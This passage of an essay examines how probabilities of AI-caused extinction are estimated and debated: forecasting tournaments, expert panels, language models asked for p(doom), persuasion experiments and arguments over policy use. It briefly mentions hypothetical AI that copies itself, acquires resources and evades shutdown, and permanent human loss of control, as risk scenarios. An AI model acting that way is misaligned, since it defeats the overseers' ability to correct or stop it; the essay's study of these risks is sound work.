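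Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by $-\ln q$ when she gave probability $q$ to what happened, they estimate about a hundred million.

These enormous numbers depend on F and G forecasting different events. One of them may then get a run of surprising outcomes, which would affect the scores far more than the gap in skill would. In a real tournament, everyone can answer the same questions. F and G would then get identical scores on the 99% of questions where their answers agree, so luck on those questions would cancel out.

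If $v$ is the variance of the difference between their scores on one question, and $d$ is the average gap, the usual bell-curve approximation gives the number of questions as

$$N\approx\frac{1.645^2\,v}{d^2}.$$

For the Brier score, $v$ is about 0.078 when the questions are different and about $\epsilon^4/3$, or 0.0000000033, when they are the same. For the logarithmic score, the average gap is about $\epsilon^2/4$, and $v$ falls from 0.5 to about $\epsilon^2/4$.

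| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1.9 trillion | 81,000 |
| Logarithmic | 2.2 billion | 108,000 |

The figure of 2.2 billion is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million because their rough calculation leaves out constant factors. The approximation is not very good for the last column, since we would expect only four or five of the events on which F and G disagree to happen. About a hundred thousand questions is a fair summary for either rule.

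Only about a thousand of those hundred thousand questions have true probabilities below 1%, and only those help distinguish F from G. An organiser who asked only about very unlikely events could therefore detect G's overestimation with roughly a thousand questions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that systematic overestimation of such risks is "simply empirically undetectable". That is too strong for a forecaster who never goes below 1%, but it becomes more reasonable as the probabilities get smaller. Detecting overestimation by a forecaster who never goes below one in ten thousand would take around a hundred thousand questions about events less likely than that.

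Real tournaments fall far short of this. The 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions, most of them about ordinary developments such as the cost of hydrogen. Its participants also made mistakes on questions where F and G would make none. Under the Brier score, F would lose her whole expected advantage if she were one percentage point off on one question in 300. So a forecaster can have an excellent overall record and still give 1% to events that happen one time in a million.

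Narayanan and Kapoor think that scoring also pushes estimates upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for putting 0% on something that happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of her range. In a footnote they specify that she should report the mean of her distribution. But the mean is what an unsure person's probability ought to be, as with the coin toss between two urns, and it may be higher than her most typical guess without being too high.

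Researchers can run a simulated world many times, which could produce enough rare events to test forecasters on. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed using such worlds to give forecasters practice with probabilities below 1%. This could show who estimates small probabilities well in a simulation, but not whether they can also estimate the chance that AI kills everyone.

### The expert panel in 2026

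The institute now also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe how 339 experts from industry, universities and policy make forecasts every month. Many of the questions have answers that can be checked, such as how much of America's electricity AI will use by 2030. Narayanan is one of the paper's many authors. His involvement is consistent with his essay with Kapoor, in which they object to using extinction forecasts in policy but support forecasting AI's progress and economic effects.

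The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a question about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, with AI as the direct cause. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

This is very different from extinction, because at today's population it would mean more than 800 million deaths but could leave more than seven billion people alive to rebuild. The definition also excludes a permanent loss of control to AI in which few people die. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of this size. Applying that ratio to the panel's 5% gives a very rough estimate of a little over 1% for extinction.

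*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, also reports how the experts' estimates of the risk depended on the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median forecasts were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and 1%, 5% and 10% in the rapid one. The rapid-scenario forecasts are therefore five times as high for 2050 and 2100 and more than twelve times as high for 2030, though the institute describes the increase as roughly fivefold.

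The rapid scenario assumes most of the AI progress that the superforecasters failed to predict, along with further progress. Even under that scenario, the median expert gave a 10% chance of a disaster by the end of the century that most people would survive. Hubinger gives a more than 10% chance that everyone dies within a decade.

The panel expects smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of about 15% that one will happen by then.

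This is hard to reconcile with the late-2025 survey by Saeri and colleagues. Their threshold for a catastrophe was the same for money but far higher for deaths, so on those two measures LEAP's event should be more likely. Yet Saeri's experts gave one risk alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Their estimate may be higher partly because they assumed no new safeguards and could count other kinds of harm. The choice of experts probably matters too.

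### AI models as forecasters

On 11 September 2026, three days after Hubinger's post, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by language models. It uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The headline figure is the median of their answers, which is the average of the middle two.

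The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results. The table compares them with human forecasts of nearly the same event, about a tenth of humanity dying because of AI.

| Forecasters | When | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, tournament | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, tournament | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
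| Experts, LEAP | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four language models, AIRO | 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 were less than half as high in 2026 as in 2022, even though AI had improved faster than almost anyone in the tournament expected. The institute recruited the two groups separately, and the earlier one included only 30 AI experts, so the difference may reflect who took part rather than experts becoming less worried.

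The four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so replacing one model could change the headline figure a lot. Harford reported on 23 September that AIRO's figure for 2050 was below 5%. If he and the institute were both right, the figure had fallen by more than a percentage point in less than two weeks.

AIRO also includes questions about much smaller harms, including AI-related incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. Harford sees this as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and may learn from them about larger ones. Models also don't tire, so researchers can run them on hundreds of such questions and rerun them whenever the news changes.

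The institute takes the models seriously mainly because one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. The result is impressive, but it has the same weakness as a human forecaster's record. A model could match the best human forecasters on elections and prices and still be wrong about extinction by a factor of a hundred.

The models may also be weaker at two things AIRO especially needs, one of which is forecasting AI itself. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

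Alexander reports that when the institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on questions that begin with "if" than on ordinary questions. AIRO relies on answers to such questions to show how the risk depends on AI's abilities. When each model assumed that the Epoch index would be at the upper quartile of its own forecast by March 2027, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

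### What 241 models say about extinction

AIRO's questions specify a deadline and a number of deaths. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the main question from the AI Impacts survey, word for word. That question sets no deadline and covers disempowerment as well as extinction. Each model answered five times at each available reasoning setting, without web access. Collecting all the answers cost about $35.

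The models' median estimate was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%. Their estimates varied far less than people's do. The middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in the 2023 survey. Nearly all the models rated losing control of AI as the most likely cause.

The models' agreement on about 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had studied the question independently, because the models learned from much of the same text. That text includes the AI Impacts results, Hinton's interviews and years of arguments about p(doom). The models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk notes that others may have done so in reasoning he did not analyse, and concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

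Shared errors greatly reduce what a large group can add. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of $r$, then averaging $n$ of them is worth only as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models would be worth about two. Nobody can measure $r$ here because nobody knows the true answer, but it could easily be higher than that.

Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. The higher estimates may reflect something about AI that less capable models fail to capture. But more capable models may also retain more of their training data, including the writings of people who are worried about AI.

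More reasoning hardly changed the models' estimates, but it widened the ranges they gave around them, mostly by raising the upper end. We might expect a model that was working out the risk from arguments to change its answer when it had longer to think, though it could also reach the same answer quickly. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher. They may be converging on the truth or on the same published numbers.

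AIRO's forecasts could have the same problem. In the table above, they are closest to those of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, whose medians have been public since 2023. The models might have produced their estimate of 12.3% by 2100 independently, but they could also have taken the experts' 12% from their training data and adjusted it slightly. In that case, averaging the two forecasts would count the experts twice, as can happen with Hinton's 10–20%.

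Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers stay the same. If such a model still gave 10%, it would not be repeating a published estimate from its training data. But that data would still include human writing about AI, so the answer might reflect the fears expressed there.

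## Experiments on whether arguments and wording change the numbers

Kauk suggests retraining language models without the estimates they have already seen. Researchers can't do this with people, but they can give people new arguments or reword the question and see whether their estimates change. If a person's p(doom) is based on arguments, it should change when she first hears a good one and stay about the same when only the wording changes.

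The 2022 tournament paid participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. Scott Alexander suspected this was because many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had hardly met the arguments before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he wasn't ready to argue with people who thought recent AI progress was hype, because he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten some smart people believed this. If these explanations were right, more time and better advocates should have brought the two sides closer.

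### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this group.

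Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This covered only extinction and a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently rules over billions of prosperous people would not count.

The sceptics read standard essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

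| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned median was 250 times the sceptical one at the start and still about 167 times at the end.

Even this narrowing had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that in the months after GPT-4 came out, governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One of these three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that fell short of catastrophe, and one gave no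 reason. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs.

The two sides seemed to understand each other. In a closing survey, each listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched. Both said the sceptics' best arguments included that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for doom is mostly theoretical. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the concerned side's argument that survival also requires many things to go right. Soares and Lifland made the same objection to Carlsmith's list of steps, so the sceptics may have missed one of the more important arguments against their way of estimating.

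Experts in other fields don't readily change one another's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% gave complicated answers. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the AI forecasters had only arguments and the news to go on.

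### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, each forecaster estimated the chance of the event and what her p(doom) would be if it happened. The table gives the median answers for five of these cruxes.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: p(doom) if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: p(doom) if it happens |
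|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median tournament superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

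The event in the top row was the strongest crux for bringing the two sides together. The evaluators could be METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, gave catastrophe a 0.20% chance and Yael gave it 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluators find these abilities, Blake would go up to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they don't, Blake would barely move and Yael would drop to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Blake thought a positive finding was 15% likely, and Yael thought 31.5%. Using a compromise probability of 22% for a positive finding, the researchers expect the gap to shrink by just over one point, or about 5%.

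The measure is demanding, so a result of 5% doesn't necessarily mean the crux is weak. A consistent person's current estimate is the average of her two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If Blake and Yael had agreed about the chance of a positive finding, the expected gap in percentage points would not have shrunk. It shrinks only because Yael thinks the finding is more likely than Blake does. So the 5% is roughly the share of their disagreement that is about what evaluators will find by 2030. The rest is about what happens later or what the finding would mean.

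All five events still have time to happen. The question about superforecasters can't resolve early because it asks what they will forecast in 2030. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would not be enough on its own to resolve the evaluators' question, because an evaluator has to conclude that AI has all three abilities. Christiano is one of the five named alignment researchers, and in his September 2026 warning he doesn't sound as if he has halved his p(doom).

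For each side, the most informative question that resolves by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if superforecasters did, but wouldn't change it at all if alignment researchers did. The concerned participants would cut their estimate by three-quarters if they learned that three alignment researchers had halved theirs. That looks like an overreaction, unless the researchers' change of mind would be a sign of very good news. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is likelier, but they couldn't rule out that people simply follow their peers.

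Some more familiar topics hardly affected the estimates. The median person on each side would not change her estimate if the American economy grew by 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, or if AI systems working alone wrote five review articles for respectable journals and five apps that reached the top ten in Apple's app store.

### An evening at Harvard

Most of the people in these studies started with firm views. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke to a more mixed audience at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35, and took questions. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

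About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents answered the general question from AI Impacts, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change sound bigger than it was. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share of people who chose 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one, and six chose a lower one.

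| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject. The experts' fall comes from just two people, but the general pattern is what we would expect if people are affected mainly by arguments that are new to them. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for everyone.

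A problem with this explanation is that, before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave roughly the same estimates as people who didn't. If hearing the case for doom raises a newcomer's estimate by 12 points and the effect lasts, those who had heard it before should have arrived with higher estimates. Perhaps they had since heard good replies, or perhaps the effect wears off in a few weeks. The newcomers who chose to attend a talk with such an alarming title may also have been unusually worried already. Kestin and Soares can't tell, because they did not survey the audience again.

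They also had no control group. After listening to a speaker for an hour, people may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. In addition, 40 people who answered the first survey didn't answer the second. A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear Soares, a sceptic or a talk about something else, and ask them again a month later. Even then, a rise after Soares's talk would show that his arguments persuade people, not that they are correct.

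### The same risk in two formats

Changing the answer format had a far larger effect than any of these debates. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample some examples of low probabilities and asked them to answer in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. Their median estimate of extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

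The second estimate is 750,000 times lower than the first, whereas the AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament differed only by a factor of eight about extinction from AI. The institute changed two things at once, so the examples, the odds, or both could have caused the drop. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because those are the small numbers that come to mind when she thinks in percentages. If she has just read about one-in-a-million events, she may think of much smaller numbers. Neither answer seems to reflect a belief she held before the survey, so it would be a mistake to treat the lower one as the public's real opinion.

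An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's main participants less, because most of the experts already had views about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but wording can affect specialists too, as it did when AI Impacts asked the researchers about losing control of AI.

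Participants in the 2023 project answered some questions twice, first in about ten minutes and later in about an hour, with slightly different wording. The concerned group's median chance that evaluators would find the three dangerous abilities was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the slow one. Another question asked about AI killing large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The group's median p(doom) if this happened was 37% in the quick version but 17% in the slow one, so the same event raised their worry in the first and lowered it in the second. Perhaps with more time they thought about how governments would respond. In the project's underlying data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the same person may also have a different p(doom) from one crux to the next. Given this variation, a change in the sceptics' median from 0.10% to 0.12% is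 too small to mean much.

Sometimes a change of wording should change the answer. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. A person could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident she is that a star will come up, and 4/6 when asked how confident she is that one could. If she thinks each uncertain side is as likely as not to have a star, her credence in rolling one is 5/12, or about 42%. Asking whether AI "could" kill everyone can cause the same confusion between possibility and probability. That confusion probably doesn't explain the graduates' answers, though, because both surveys asked how likely extinction was.

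### Why the disagreement lasts

The forecasters in the 2023 project may have changed their estimates so little because they had already taken the arguments into account. The sceptics had just been through a four-month tournament, and many of the concerned participants studied AI risk for a living. If so, the arguments should persuade newcomers more, and the Harvard results give some support to this explanation.

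This could explain why the two groups' estimates stayed put, but not why they are so far apart. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, a person's odds after hearing an argument are her odds before it multiplied by a number that represents the argument's strength:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\text{strength}.$$

The median estimates at the end of the project were 20% and 0.12%, or odds of 0.25 and 0.0012, which differ by a factor of about 208. If both sides thought the arguments equally strong, their odds must have differed by that factor before they heard any of them. If they started with the same odds, one side must think the arguments about 208 times as strong as the other side does. A mixture of the two is more likely, but in every case much of the gap comes from judgements that the arguments don't settle.

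Rosenberg and colleagues found differences of both kinds. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought about the large mammals that died out on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned participants also put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted without a real example.

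The sceptics also expected powerful AI and saw serious long-term risks. Their median forecast gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. They gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, compared with the concerned group's 40%. This agreement seems to come mostly from the longer period rather than the milder outcomes, because the sceptics still gave only a 1% chance that AI will kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100, while the concerned group gave 32%. The median sceptic's date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the median concerned participant's was 2045. So the groups disagree a great deal about how quickly AI will have these effects, and people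 can gather evidence about that.

People do sometimes give up firmly held beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites work in which a chatbot gave people evidence against the conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. But conspiracy theories usually make claims about past events, so there are facts to check, whereas sceptics about AI doom mostly hear arguments about machines that don't exist yet.

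Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about which side the result reflected badly on. One argued that if a long argument about the future fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. The same reader added that safety researchers have a motive to believe the argument, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Another reader had pointed out that sceptics can appeal to the historical record, while anyone predicting a break with it has to rely on theory.

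The first reader's argument is weaker because the institute did not choose its superforecasters at random. It chose people who had put the risk below 1% after months of discussion in the tournament, so it would have left out any superforecaster whom the arguments had already persuaded. A researcher who had been talked out of her worries was also unlikely to join the concerned group. Because of this selection, the project was more likely to find people holding firm than changing their minds.

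## Whether a probability without data or a tested model can carry weight

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard every published p(doom). They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024, and reissued the piece in October 2026 because nobody had since found a more rigorous way to produce the numbers. They ask readers to imagine them announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone would want to see their evidence first, and they think people have stopped asking for it when the subject is AI.

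### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can defend a probability in only three ways.

A forecaster can estimate a probability from past frequencies. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be accurate enough for selling insurance.

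A forecaster without data can use a model she has reason to trust. In one story, Sherlock Holmes works out that a thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. He can then calculate his chance of catching the thief without records of similar thefts.

A forecaster without data or a tested model can use her judgement to estimate a probability from everything she knows. She can't fully show a sceptic how she got the number, so she points to her record on other questions, but that record is weak evidence of her skill with very rare events.

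Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI have neither data nor a tested model behind them. People have suggested extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these involved losing control of a superintelligent machine. The estimate also depends heavily on which reference class is chosen. If species typically last about a million years, the chance of one dying out in a given century is about 0.01%. Someone who looks only at large mammals after humans reached their continent could easily get a figure a thousand times higher.

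Forecasting AI extinction differs from ordinary forecasting in degree rather than in kind, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. When forecasters considered whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but Philip Tetlock pointed out that they could still compare it with failed negotiations or with countries leaving other agreements. AI extinction is much further from any precedent. Models based on the human brain, like the one Carlsmith cited, can at best help predict when powerful AI will arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

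### How scientists estimate the risk from asteroids

People can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate the chance of one.

Researchers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and impacts become rarer with size in a regular pattern. They extend this pattern to estimate how often much larger impacts happen. They then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how powerful an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The frequency of impacts above that threshold gives the probability of such a disaster.

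Suppose the number of impacts per year with energy of at least $E$ is

$$N(E)=E^{-a},$$

where an impact of one unit happens once a year and observations suggest that $a=1$. If it takes a million units to darken the sky, such an impact happens about once in a million years, or with a chance of 0.01% per century. If $a$ is really 1.1, the chance is about 0.0025%. An error of this size makes the estimate four times too high, which is tolerable for many purposes.

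Thousands of observations are not enough by themselves to make a probability reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries the same method on terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a similar curve, and extending it to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this very seriously. The data cover death tolls across about three factors of ten, and the extrapolation covers another seven. Terrorists also change their methods, unlike rocks, which obey the same physics at every size and in every year. The curve's exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over seven factors of ten that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

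Even with asteroids, the calculation leaves out what people would do. Scientists can estimate how often a huge asteroid will head for Earth much better than they can estimate whether humanity would deflect it. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the asteroid estimate is still meaningful without human action. An estimate for AI cannot leave human action out, because people build AI. It is also unclear how to define the risk "if nobody tries to prevent it", since companies work on making their systems controllable partly so that they can sell them.

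### What governments owe the public

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who publishes odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore the odds, but they can't opt out of a law. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, the companies and their users will reasonably want to know why. An official who replies that a respected researcher feels the risk is about 10% hasn't given the public any evidence or reasoning to examine.

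They do not object to research that forecasts extinction, and they accept that companies and other private decision makers may find the forecasts helpful. In the preface to the 2026 reissue, they add that it is generally good to be quantitative about the future and that they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

Talking Points Memo makes the stronger claim that people are putting probabilities on things without any "ability or framework" to do so. If that were true, the numbers would be useless to private individuals too. Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes seem to agree, as when they call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". But their argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on this. Even if Evan Hubinger had excellent grounds for his "over 10%", a government would still have to explain them before banning anything.

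The demand for public reasons can also apply to AI companies. If a company builds a system that its own staff think has a 10% chance of killing everyone, it exposes billions of people to a risk they never agreed to, and those people could reasonably reject the company's reasons for taking it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the people who want restrictions. That is fair if building superintelligence is an ordinary use of one's freedom, but much less fair if it endangers everyone else. People disagree about whether it does partly because they disagree about the size of the risk, so the demand for public reasons can't replace an estimate of that risk.

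### Whether a guess is better than no number

Scott Alexander has long defended made-up statistics, arguing that people have to decide one way or another. titotal gives the example of Tanzania's population. Most people don't know it, but they know it is more than ten and less than a trillion, and a decision based on a rough figure may be better than one based on no figure. Likewise, a government that allows companies to build superintelligence is acting as if the risk is acceptable, even if no official names a probability.

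This is true, but a decision reveals much less than a probability. Suppose a treaty would be worth signing only if the risk is above 10%. A minister who rejects it might think the risk is 9%, or one in a billion, or even 30% if she expects other countries to cheat. She has to judge the risk, but she may only need to judge whether it is above 10%. titotal adds that a guess about Tanzania can't be wrong by more than about a factor of 100,000, because everyone knows roughly how large and small countries can be, but a guess about extinction has no such limits.

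Another defence is that numbers are less vague than words and easier to criticise. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), Alexander points out that "very unlikely" could describe reaching Mars, Pluto or another galaxy by 2050, whereas a space agency might act differently on a 5% chance than on a 25% chance. He also mentions Samotsvety, a forecasting team that is well calibrated even on one-off political events, which it forecasts without a formal model. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him about forecasting in general, but doubt that forecasters' skill extends to human extinction from AI.

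Stating beliefs as probabilities can expose mistakes that words would hide. One person who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor described someone who puts the chance of doom at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise her p(doom) to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the attack scenario alone gives ten times her total. The example was meant to show that probabilities are useful, and its unintended inconsistency supports that point. If she had said only that doom was extremely unlikely and that an attack would worry her, nobody could have noticed the problem.

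An estimate of 10% given without reasoning is harder to criticise, because others can only compare it with the speaker's other numbers. This is a good reason for forecasters to explain their process and evidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask. People can also disagree about whether a given probability is low. Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimistic, which puts their limit at around 0.015%.

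### Which way uncertainty points

Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can know the risk of extinction from AI, but they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase that risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that, and why the policies they want, which should help even if the risk is negligible, shouldn't also have to help if it is high. The objection seems right, because someone who can't estimate the risk can't assume it is close to zero.

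But uncertainty isn't a reason for a high number either. Alexander writes that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That figure depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. If they list extinction, permanent loss of control and neither, extinction gets only a third. Alexander doesn't rely on the 50%, because he thinks everyone knows more than nothing. Most technologies haven't destroyed the world, which suggests a low starting point, although AI seems more likely to do so than a trivial invention.

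titotal describes a man called Ed who is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have an enormous eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and doesn't want to sound overconfident, so he says 5%. Scientists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Ed could have done much better without learning any geology, because he knows that disasters on that scale are very rare. That knowledge is less helpful with AI. People have lived near volcanoes throughout history, but never alongside machines more capable than themselves, so their long survival is weak evidence that they would survive that.

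### Reasons without a frequency

An argument can make it reasonable to think AI is dangerous even though there is no record of AI catastrophes. Similarly, a jury can become almost certain that a butler committed a murder without knowing how often butlers commit murder, because the evidence fits that explanation far better than the others.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander responds to the psychologist's doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can be extended from animals to people to superintelligence. He replies that each generation of GPT models has been better than the last at nearly everything. He cites research in which one common factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He also sees no good argument that progress will stop just short of human ability. These points should make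 a sceptic more confident that AI will surpass people, even though none of them is a frequency.

It does much less to show that AI would then kill them. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Trends in test scores can't show whether one in five is a better estimate than one in fifty, because that depends on what the machines would want and whether people could stop them. Carlsmith's later premises had the same gap. Arguments still leave a wide range of estimates, though they can make some very hard to defend, such as one in a billion from someone who accepts that superintelligence is coming soon and that nobody knows how to control it.

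### A range instead of a single number

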